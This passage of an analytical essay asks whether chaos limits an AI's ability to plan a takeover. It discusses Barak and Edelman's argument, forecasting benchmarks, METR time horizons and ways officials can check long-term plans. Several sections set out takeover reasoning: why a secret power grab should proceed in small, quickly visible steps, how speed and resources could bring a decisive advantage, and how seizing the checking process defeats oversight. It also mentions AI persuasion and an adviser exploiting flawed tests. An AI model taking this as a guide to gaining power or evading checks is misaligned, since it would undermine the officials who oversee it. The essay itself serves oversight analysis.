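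Other researchers have tried to steer storms instead of weakening them. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, simulated Hurricane Sandy, which struck New York and New Jersey in 2012. Disturbing the air at carefully chosen places six days before landfall moved the storm's track by 323 km, while disturbances of the same energy at random places moved it by 98 km on average. Timing also made a large difference. Disturbing the air over the North Pacific a day before the storm turned towards the coast moved the track by 617 km.

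*Weather Jiu-Jitsu* (Huang, Liu and Lall, 2026) describes simulated disturbances that warmed the air by 7–10°C at two or three places. Huang, Liu and Lall acknowledge that no existing technology could produce disturbances that strong. The simulated response may also be wrong, because some AI weather models misrepresent how small errors grow, and a model with that flaw could also misrepresent how a small nudge grows.

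In Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, the atmospheric scientist Kerry Emanuel says that a weaker nudge needs more time to grow, so people would have to apply it earlier, when its results are harder to predict. He also points out that the simulated change in Hurricane Sandy's track took the storm dangerously close to Nantucket. The simulation used a single push, but lead researcher Qin Huang told Gizmodo that a working system would have to re-evaluate and correct the storm's path at each step.

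Even perfect local control would fail after a while, because the atmosphere has no walls. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, studied a controller that can act only inside a small region and wants the weather there to follow a chosen course. Errors outside the region keep growing and flow in. With strong control, the time before the error inside exceeds its starting size is about

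$$T \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{(\gamma + \lambda)\,E_{\text{in}}}{b\,E_{\text{out}}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the growth rate of errors outside, $\gamma$ is how fast the controller suppresses errors inside, $b$ is how strongly the outside affects the inside, and $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the initial differences from the chosen course. This is another logarithm. When $\gamma$ is much larger than $\lambda$, doubling the strength of control only gains about as much time as outside errors take to double.

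Sawada checked this in 100 simulations of a chaotic surface. Controls covering the whole surface could keep it on course if they were dense and strong enough. When the same controls covered only a small square, the error fell briefly and then grew rapidly. These controls worked for longer when the chosen course differed from the natural one mainly inside the square.

The finance ministry also controls a small part of a larger system. It can set taxes at home, but a recession among its trading partners will eventually affect its economy. It can respond by choosing a new target every year, which may be sensible policy, but it would then no longer be carrying out the plan that officials approved.

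Field trials can also fail to show whether an intervention worked. Project Stormfury, in which American aircraft seeded hurricanes with silver iodide in the 1960s and 1970s, never established whether seeding weakened them, because there were few trials and hurricanes also weaken on their own. A controller has trouble learning from its corrections if it can't tell what effect they had, and the ministry will often have this problem after changing several policies in one year.

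### Ways to need less forecasting

A controller can sometimes remove the variability instead of following it. A pendulum normally falls over if somebody stands it on end. But if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough, it stays upright with no sensor and no forecast. For a light rod of length $l$ with a weight at the end, this happens when

$$a^2\omega^2 > 2gl$$

where $a$ is the amplitude of the vibration, $\omega$ its angular frequency and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity. A 20 cm rod needs about 32 vibrations a second with an amplitude of 1 cm. Fast vibration can also hold a double pendulum upright, although its free motion is chaotic.

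Governments do something similar when they insure bank deposits. People whose savings are safe have little reason to join a bank run, so nobody needs to predict when they will panic. Rationing and fixed exchange rates also make behaviour more regular, as long as the government can enforce them. An AI with enough power could make a society more predictable by restricting what people can do. This is a reason not to take comfort in how unpredictable free people are.

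Another approach is to choose a plan that does acceptably well in many possible futures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed this into a method called robust decision making. Analysts simulate each policy in hundreds or thousands of futures, without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They look for the conditions where a policy does badly, then revise the policy and test it again. They often compare policies by regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

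Here is an invented example for the fuel subsidy, with gains to the country in billions of dollars:

| Policy | Oil price halves | Oil price stays the same | Oil price doubles | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the subsidy at once | 10 | 6 | −12 | 10 |
| Phase it out and pay cash to poor households | 7 | 5 | −2 | 3 |
| Keep it | 1 | 0 | −4 | 9 |

Phasing the subsidy out is the best policy only if the oil price doubles, but it is close to the best in the other two futures. If those two are equally likely, ending the subsidy at once has a higher average gain only when the chance of a doubling is below one in six. A ministry that can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 30% can phase the subsidy out without settling on an estimate, at a cost of at most $3 billion.

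The method protects only against futures that somebody thought to include. It is weaker against an opponent, who will look for one the planner left out and try to bring it about. The robust policy may also achieve less. An AI that wanted to seize power might find no plan that worked acceptably in most futures, although the ministry, whose aims are more modest, might find several.

### What correction requires of a society

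Correction works only if observations arrive before errors grow too large. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in one day, and regulators closed it the next morning. Most governments publish national accounts only once a quarter, weeks after the quarter ends, and often revise them later. An AI that reads card payments and freight records every day could correct a mistake before officials who rely on published statistics knew about it. The officials could narrow the gap by demanding the same data, but they would also need tools to interpret it quickly.

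The controller's levers also have to be strong enough. On 16 September 1992, the British government raised interest rates from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15% to defend the pound's fixed exchange rate, but still had to give up the fixed rate that evening. People can also learn how a controller behaves and exploit it, which the gamekeeper's animals can't do. For example, banks that expect the government to rescue them may take bigger risks, so the correction makes the next crisis more likely.

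Correction also depends on the planner being able to survive and undo its errors. In the 50-step plan, a second attempt at each failed step raised the chance of success to about 60%. If one failure in ten ends the plan, the chance falls to 38%, and if half of failures do, it falls to 6%. Most mistakes in a retraining scheme are survivable. A secret attempt to seize power is closer to the case where half of failures end the plan if people are watching carefully, because any failed step may expose it.

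Finally, the controller needs continued access to the system. A government can lose an election halfway through its plan, and an AI can lose its data or its authority. Officials therefore have many chances to stop a plan that relies on daily corrections, but can do little about one whose effects no longer depend on the AI. Stopping may become dangerous, though, if the AI is holding the economy in a state that would not last without it. Officials would then need people or a second control system able to take over, and would have to practise the handover while the AI was still running.

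## Whether an AI could still gain a decisive advantage

An AI and the people who might oppose it can both correct their mistakes as they go, so neither needs to foresee everything. Whether the AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else depends on how much better it would be than its opponents. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that it would be much better at short tasks but only slightly better at long-term strategy.

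### The AI chief executive and the AI adviser

Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science. They call the goals of such work short-term, because people can judge a program or a bridge design on its own merits. A company's strategy for the next decade and the finance ministry's ten-year plan are long-term, because nobody can assess them with confidence until they have been carried out.

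Barak and Edelman say that to take over, a powerful AI with long-term goals would have to defeat people who have powerful short-term AIs to help them. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. If the human chief executive can keep up, long-term planning gives the AI no decisive advantage.

Barak and Edelman think a human could keep up with an AI because skill at processing information matters less the further ahead one plans. Beyond the prediction horizon, even a sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to skip questions that are very easy or nearly impossible and work on those in between, where effort helps most. They expect AI to be most useful at intermediate horizons.

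Long-term strategy is also hard to learn by trial and error. If each action has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, only about 1 in 23,000 attempts gets through 1,000 actions. A system rewarded only at the end would therefore almost never receive a reward. Unlike a chess program, a company can't return to an earlier position and try another move.

An AI adviser could explain how a decision would improve something people can measure, such as how selling a product at a loss would raise market share. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy with no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after examining millions of continuations. The company would have to follow it for years on trust. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would agree to this, or that such elaborate strategies would work in an unpredictable world, though they don't claim that an AI could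 never plan for the long term.

### Test scores of Swedish leaders

As evidence, Barak and Edelman use Swedish men's scores on the army's entrance tests, which Dal Bó and colleagues compiled by occupation.

| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 |
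| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 |

Leaders score lower on tests of cognitive ability than doctors and economists, although large companies pay their chief executives far more. Barak and Edelman argue that if leadership depended mainly on processing information, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the population in cognitive ability, about three standard deviations above average.

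The army scored its test from 1 to 9, so the highest possible score is only about two standard deviations above average. A group three standard deviations above average therefore couldn't have shown up in the data. The leaders did score well below the maximum, but there are other reasons to doubt the explanation.

Among chief executives, scores rise with company size. By Barak and Edelman's argument they should fall, because running a larger company presumably involves longer horizons and more people. The gap between chief executives of small and large companies is 0.9 points, more than the 0.7-point gap between large-company chief executives and doctors.

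The groups also reached their jobs in different ways. Medical schools select students largely by grades, while voters and boards also look for other qualities. AI Impacts points out that a trade-off between intelligence and a quality such as charisma would explain the scores equally well. An AI might not face that trade-off.

Which jobs count as long-term is also debatable. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay objected that science depends on long-term programmes. The mathematician Richard Hamilton, for example, outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof.

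Even without these problems, the data would only measure how much differences among people matter. No Swedish chief executive could read every company contract overnight or work in a thousand places at once, as an AI might.

### How far the gap closes

AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, and concludes that the difference in skill between people and AI may be smaller than many people expect. But it argues that Barak and Edelman haven't shown the difference to be close to zero. Finding the best rule of thumb for a chaotic system can itself be difficult, and many things that people do badly aren't inherently unpredictable, as recent progress in hurricane forecasting shows.

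Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay on chaos raised the more general objection that unpredictability doesn't prevent large achievements, since people have travelled to the moon and survived in Antarctica without being able to forecast next month's weather. This is a good objection to the claim that planning in a complex world is hopeless. It is less effective against Barak and Edelman, who compare two planners and don't deny that either could achieve a great deal. The Antarctic example also involves no opponent trying to prevent success.

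Another reader imagined software that does the work of ten trillion capable people, each running at 100 times human speed. It might predict no further ahead than a good human forecaster, but it would still have an enormous advantage. An advantage depends on how abilities compare, so a limit on forecasting that applies to everyone can still leave one side ahead.

Barak and Edelman could answer that people would have such software too. Their argument then depends on people having AI that is about as good as the AI they face, and on being able to trust it. It also depends on the human contributing something useful, or at least not making the results worse. Chess shows that an advantage from human help can disappear. Barak and Edelman note that teams of people and chess programs consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament of this kind since programs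 became much stronger, presumably because the human partner would now be superfluous. However, they count winning at chess as a short-term goal, so they can expect strategy to be different without contradicting themselves.

Chess also shows that somebody can foresee the winner without foreseeing the moves, a point that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has long emphasised. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated $d$ points above an opponent has an expected score of

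$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 800 points gives 0.99. An onlooker who can't predict a single move of a strong engine can therefore be almost certain that it will beat an amateur. By the same reasoning, people's inability to imagine how an AI would defeat them is no evidence that it couldn't.

But chess ratings summarise thousands of earlier games with the same rules, and nobody has a rating for struggles over the control of a country. Skill also matters more in chess than in many other contests. In matching pennies, it gives no advantage against an opponent who tosses a fair coin. Most real conflicts are probably somewhere in between, so the outcome would depend partly on how often the two sides meet. A side with a small edge is almost certain to win most of a thousand independent contests, but the edge helps little if a single contest decides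 everything. An AI with a modest advantage would therefore do best to pursue its aim through many small steps whose results it can see quickly.

### Forecasting and persuasion as test cases

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the idea of a low ceiling easier to test. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple software. They also predict this for persuading people to act against their own interests. They think skilled people are already close to the limit at both tasks.

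The AI Futures Project, a research group that expects much faster change, replied that people were adopting AI unusually quickly and that nobody had shown a natural limit on how fast it could improve. Neither point settles whether there is a low limit on how good AI can get at forecasting and persuasion.

AI Impacts gives a reason why chaos might limit an AI's advantage in persuasion. A superintelligent AI could try to manipulate someone by simulating their brain, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that worked best. But parts of the brain behave chaotically, and tiny errors in a model of its neurons typically become large in less than a second. If that chaos affects the person's decision, the simulation will soon differ from the person. The AI would then have to rely on general knowledge of how people behave, as human persuaders do.

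One of Heninger and Johnson's readers objected that human manipulators succeed all the time without simulating anyone. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, a language model was better than paid human persuaders at talking quiz-takers into wrong answers, even though wrong answers cost the quiz-takers money. The stakes were small, so this is only weak evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. AI Impacts suggests studying how well people can brainwash one another, but says it hasn't done so. An AI that can speak to millions of people at once may not need to be exceptionally persuasive with any of them.

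### Parity with the best human forecasters

There is much better evidence on forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have an outstanding record of predicting world events. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, published by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger in October 2025, reported that superforecasters still had a modest lead. It also mentioned that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need another 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two.

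About nine months later, in July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first to rank above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about unique events.

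Cassi's p-value was 0.41, and those of the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so "statistically indistinguishable" here means that the test couldn't rule out equal accuracy. It couldn't rule out a small human lead either. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its method of extrapolating from them becomes less reliable over time.

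Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to that comparison in *Not So Fast*. In 2024 the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Experiments have found that teams outperform individuals. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the betting markets. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had received with the questions.

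*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that by 11 August ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters and that none had reliably beaten the market prices. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest. Matching superforecasters on these questions may therefore require little more than reading the market well, though the superforecasters' own scores may also reflect little more than that.

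Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids an outdated baseline by having ten professionals answer the same questions as the AI bots each season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
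|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant (p = 0.935). According to Good Judgment's essay, Metaculus professionals have won every season by a large margin, but the margin had become small by spring 2026. The best individual forecasters are still human. Professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine the previous season. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so bots in general are still much worse than professionals.

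These results cover short horizons. The 297 questions Metaculus scored in the spring were about events due by the end of May. An AI that forecasts a few months ahead as well as a professional may still be unable to predict what an economy will look like in ten years. The evidence so far fits both Barak and Edelman's argument and Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, since the best systems match trained people but don't clearly outperform them.

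### A ceiling or a stage

If people and AI have reached the same level because the remaining errors are due to chance, AI forecasters won't improve much further. But they may soon surpass people if they are still improving and just happen to be at the human level now.

The bots' current level looks temporary, since they are improving rapidly and nothing suggests that progress must stop at human level. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 is too small to show whether progress is slowing. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that AI forecasters aren't near their ceiling, because some of their faults are easy to fix. For example, they can't read certain web pages that people can. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but also wrote a year earlier that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. However, no ForecastBench entrant beat market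 prices. This could mean that the prices already contain most of what anyone can know, or that the entrants weren't yet good enough.

Even if AI forecasts can't become much more accurate than human ones, they can still be much faster and cheaper. De Neufville says an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. An AI planner that is no more accurate than a superforecaster but can make 10,000 forecasts in a morning can compare far more plans than a person can.

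Researchers can measure the ceiling in a simulated world by returning to the same moment, running it forward 1,000 times and counting how often an event occurs. They can't do this for real events, which happen only once. They can also use the simulation to test how well AI answers the questions that matter most to a planner.

### Forecasting what an action would do

Forecasting tournaments mostly test how well people predict what will happen. A planner has to predict what would happen if it took a particular action, and a forecaster who is good at the first isn't necessarily good at the second.

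*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) distinguishes conditional forecasts from causal ones. A conditional forecast gives $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of $Y$ in cases where $X$ occurs, while a causal forecast gives $P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X))$, the probability of $Y$ if somebody makes $X$ happen.

Suppose that half of all years are crisis years. Governments end fuel subsidies in 80% of crisis years and 20% of normal ones, because a crisis leaves them short of money. Unemployment rises in 70% of crisis years and 20% of normal ones, whatever happens to the subsidy. Four-fifths of the years in which a subsidy ends are then crisis years, so

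$$P(\text{rise} \mid \text{subsidy ends}) = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 60\%$$

Unemployment rises in 30% of years when the subsidy stays. A forecast of 60% for years when the subsidy ends would be accurate, but a ministry that kept its subsidy for this reason would gain nothing, because if governments ended subsidies at random, unemployment would rise in 45% of years whether the subsidy ended or not.

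Alexander suggests that AI could build causal forecasts from many conditional ones. The ministry's AI could compare crisis years only with other crisis years, then do the same for wars, elections and other circumstances. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which would be too many for a human team to work through but easy for an AI. The method works only if the AI includes every circumstance that influences both the policy and the result, and has reliable forecasts even for combinations that may never have occurred.

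Such forecasts are hard to check because a country either ends its subsidy or keeps it, so no one can observe both outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore used Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) reports a June pilot in which some forecasting errors were almost five times as large 210 turns ahead as 30 turns ahead. A full test followed in November.

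For that test, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models reports on eight games between computer-controlled civilisations. The reports stopped at turn 60, and the models forecast events up to turn 210. The researchers replayed each game 1,000 times to obtain the true probability $q$ of each event, then scored each forecast $f$ by $(f - q)^2$, so a perfect forecaster would score zero.

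On events that were neither very likely nor very unlikely, the best model scored 0.103, a typical error of about 32 percentage points. The base rate, which is the average probability of the same kind of event in the other games, beat every model with a score of 0.074, or about 27 points. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the models hadn't seen the other games, but it suggests that the ministry's AI could learn more from the records of other countries than from thinking harder about its own.

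Lee and colleagues then told the models one true fact about what happened later and asked them to revise their forecasts. Where the fact made a real difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86–94% of the time. But they misjudged the size of the change so badly that their forecasts didn't improve on average.

The Freeciv games tested conditional forecasts. To test causal ones, Lee and colleagues used a simulated epidemic in a population of 5,000 and asked models how many people would catch the disease if 25%, 50% or 90% received a vaccine. All 23 models scored did better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models tended to do better. Yet when there was no vaccine, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard textbook epidemic equations, which used only the information in the report.

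The epidemic results therefore reflect the models' current ability rather than an upper limit, since a simple method made better use of the same information. Lee and colleagues also ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where they could. A planner that wrote and ran the equations itself would presumably do at least as well as the equations did. It is harder to tell how much better anyone could do in Freeciv, because the replays start from the complete state of the game and the reports leave out much of that state.

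The effects of novel actions are also difficult to forecast. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) tested how well models forecast the response of simulated systems to a change in their inputs. The models did well when the change repeated something in the system's history, but much worse when it was new. For new changes, forecasts were less accurate when more inputs changed together, and more accurate when the history contained more events to learn from. The ministry's combination of measures is untried, so its effects would be among the harder ones to forecast.

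Alexander reports that experts at the Forecasting Research Institute expect conditional forecasting to improve gradually and think AI is still worse at it than the best superforecasters. So a tournament score that matches superforecasters overstates how well an AI can plan. This weakness matters less for an AI that can test its actions on a small scale, since a trial measures an effect the AI would otherwise have to forecast.

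Forecasters also have trouble predicting rapid growth. In Lee and colleagues' tests on historical measles outbreaks, models gave cases 20 weeks ahead a 25% chance of exceeding a given level, but cases exceeded it 82% of the time. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. OpenAI released its solution to one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September. A new technology could surprise overseers who rely on such forecasts, even if the AI that developed it hadn't foreseen it long in advance either.

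### Long tasks with quick feedback

AI agents have become much better at long tasks. The research organisation METR measures this with a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and was doubling about every 3.6 months.

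At that rate, it would reach ten years of full-time work, or about 20,000 hours, in a little under three years. But a task that takes ten years of work is different from a plan whose results take ten years to appear. A programmer on a long project can run the code every few minutes to see whether it works. An AI might write the ministry's plan in a day, but no amount of extra work would show right away whether the plan was good.

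METR also tried tasks that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told reporters that this was unsurprising. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm. Barak and Edelman wrote when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, so they underestimated how far it would spread. They were right, however, about what would make it difficult to use.

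Simulated businesses and games last longer than most software tasks. In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an AI runs a vending machine for a simulated year, ordering stock, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in this test. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the video game *Pokémon Red* in May 2026, in about 112,000 steps. Agents can also deal with human rivals. In 2022, Meta's Cicero ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game in an online league of *Diplomacy*, a strategy game in which players negotiate alliances and often break them.

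The agent learns quickly in all of these tests whether it is making progress:

| Task | Length | When feedback arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Software tasks | Up to 27 hours of human work | Within seconds or minutes |
| Vending machine | One simulated year | Every simulated day |
| *Pokémon Red* | About 112,000 steps | After almost every step |
| *Diplomacy* | Dozens of moves | After every round |
| Forecasting tournament | A few months | After weeks or months |
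| The ministry's plan | Ten years | After months or years |

They are therefore poor evidence that an AI could carry out a strategy whose effects stay hidden for years, but better evidence that it could pursue a distant aim by dividing it into many smaller ones with visible results, such as earning money or completing a piece of software. An AI may not always find a way to divide its aim like this. Quick results can also mislead, as when a company meets its sales target by annoying customers it will need next year.

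### Advantages that need little foresight

AI Impacts describes a kind of takeover story in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly alters a listener's tone of voice. This affects the next person the listener meets, and a long chain of events ends in disaster. Chaos makes such a plan absurd, because the AI would have to predict exactly how each person will behave, and tiny influences could change what they do. The AI would have to keep intervening to correct for those changes, which it couldn't do from inside the box.

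Other routes to power require much less prediction. An AI might act faster than its opponents, run more copies of itself, develop better technology or accumulate more resources. It would only have to know how to stay ahead for the next few months, not what the world will look like in ten years.

Suppose one actor starts with 1% of the world's resources and increases them by 30% a year, while everyone else's grow by 3%. The actor would own half of the total after about 20 years, or after about seven if it doubled its resources every year. It would not have to forecast individual prices or elections, but it would have to keep finding profitable uses for more resources and prevent others from copying its methods or stopping it.

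A lead in speed may already be forming in AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times. A developer that kept up double speed for 18 months while its rivals stayed at the old rate would gain a lead equal to 18 months of ordinary progress. The lead would be smaller if the rivals had similar AI. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

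Barak and Edelman doubt that such a lead would grow without limit. If AI improves mainly through more computing power, an AI can't keep improving just by rewriting its own code. It would need more chips and electricity, which take time to obtain and are hard to hide. How much this slows an AI down depends on the unknown extent to which its methods could improve on the hardware it already has.

Opponents can also correct their course. One of Heninger and Johnson's readers pointed out that a controller with a faster feedback loop needs much less intelligence to cancel someone else's interference, unless the interference disables the controller. A bank that checks its accounts every minute can notice missing money without understanding a thief's ten-year strategy. This protection is weakest against a thief who acts faster than the bank can check its accounts, or who has gained control of the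 checking process.

An AI could still gain a decisive advantage through speed or resources, even though chaos rules out plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions. Such an advantage would usually leave visible signs as it grew. Officials can count a much more capable AI's chips, limit its spending and ask why it needs more, even if they can't forecast what it would do with ten times as much computing power. They would have to do this while the AI's lead could still be reversed.

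## Checking a plan whose effects lie in the future

Limits on an AI's chips and spending can keep it from getting too far ahead, but they don't settle whether the finance ministry should approve a ten-year plan. Officials can check such a plan by waiting for the outcome, following the AI's reasoning, or asking for a proof that the results will stay within a stated bound.

### Waiting, following and proving

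Waiting to see a plan's results is the way of checking it that requires the least understanding. Officials who can't follow the argument for a retraining scheme can still count how many of its graduates find work. But this check works only if the results arrive in time, officials can trace them to the plan, and the country can survive them if they are bad.

Ruling out rare disasters also takes a long record. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, it probably fails less than once per million miles. This is a little generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of covering its first million without a failure. To be 95% confident, the company needs about three million such miles, which a large fleet can cover in weeks. By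 the same reasoning, a ministry that wanted to be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such plans end in bankruptcy would have to watch 29 similar plans succeed in a row, which would take one country 290 years at ten years each. Records also go out of date, for instance if people drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

Officials can follow the reasoning before anything has happened, so this method is more useful when effects are slow or irreversible. But the argument must be short enough to read and rest on premises they can check. A proof can cover more, including cases that nobody thought to list, but it requires a model of the system and a precise statement of what must not happen.

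| | Waiting for the outcome | Following the reasoning | Proving a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Results that officials can measure | An argument short enough to check | A sound model and a precise limit |
| Slow effects | The answer comes too late | Works if people understand every link | Works if the model stays valid |
| Tangled effects | Officials can't tell which measure did what | Too many branches to follow | Works only for limits that hold however people react |
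| Irreversible effects | The harm has already happened | Works, but a mistake is permanent | Works, but a mistake in the model is permanent |

### The adviser and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman's AI adviser, which justifies each decision separately, is much easier to check than their AI chief executive, whose strategy people must take on trust. If every step makes measurable progress, managers can stop after any of them and keep the gains. But if a long strategy loses money in year three, the board can't tell whether it is failing or going as planned.

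The ministry's plan could contain both kinds of proposal. The retraining scheme is an adviser's proposal, since officials can judge it by its own results. But the AI might also propose ending the fuel subsidy in year three because it expects this to cause wage disputes that split an alliance of unions. Otherwise, it predicts, the alliance would block the port reforms in year seven. Officials would have to trust that forecast, and for four years they would see only the disputes.

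Even a long-term plan can be checkable. A bridge must stand for decades, yet Barak and Edelman count its design as work that people can judge on its merits, because engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. A town that ordered a bridge in 1875 had to trust its engineer, much as a board would have to trust an AI chief executive. The same figures show that a better theory of engineering later cut the collapse rate to less than 0.4% per decade. That theory reliably connected what engineers could measure beforehand with what would happen after the bridge was built. Officials have something similar for the number of future pensioners, but not for the combined effect of a subsidy cut, two ports and a new tax schedule.

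An AI adviser can also mislead people. If it recommends selling at a loss to gain market share, a company may keep gaining share until it goes bankrupt. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that an AI trained to satisfy an engineer's tests may exploit flaws in them, and expect standard training techniques to deal with this. That is more plausible for load tests on a bridge than for market share. A series of steps that each look sensible can also add up to something nobody would have approved, such as a tax office that only the AI knows how to run.

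### Is checking easier than finding?

Barak and Edelman have another reason to expect people to keep up with AI. In theoretical computer science, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so they think even a very complex AI could explain its reasoning to a simple checker. They add that undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

People can check some AI-written mathematical proofs without reading them. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Andrew Wiles published the first proof of the theorem in 1995, and mathematicians needed months to verify its 129 pages. In 2026, Claude took 11 days to write a version that a computer can check, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A small program checks every step. As the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann pointed out in *Prediction* (2025), it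 doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it and make the AI try again.

The claim is much weaker for a strategy against people who respond. An AI can prove that a maze has a way out just by showing the route, but proving that a strategy works whatever an opponent does means accounting for every possible reply. With 30 possible replies per turn, there are about 24 million sequences of replies after five turns and about 590 trillion after ten.

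Sometimes a short argument can show that a plan works however events unfold. Suppose two players take turns placing equal coins on a round table, and the first who can't fit one loses. The first player can always win by starting in the exact centre and then placing each later coin directly opposite the other player's last one. But there may be no such argument, as with Barak and Edelman's queen sacrifice.

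Their claim also assumes that people can check the answer today. A forecast such as "Median income will be a fifth higher in year ten" doesn't follow from any set of axioms. To check it, officials would need to know roughly as much about the economy as the AI needed to know to make it, and perhaps more if the AI left out something important.

### Proofs about software

Barak and Edelman suggested that people helped by AI could prove the security of far more software. Four years after their essay, AI companies have begun to do this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs had previously taken experts years.

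The project began with fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any crash it. Engineers turned the expected result of each test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, and Claude wrote a proof for the proof checker Rocq to verify. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 test programs and took a few weeks. Each proof shows that a program will end normally, without a crash or a memory error, for any input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have established this.

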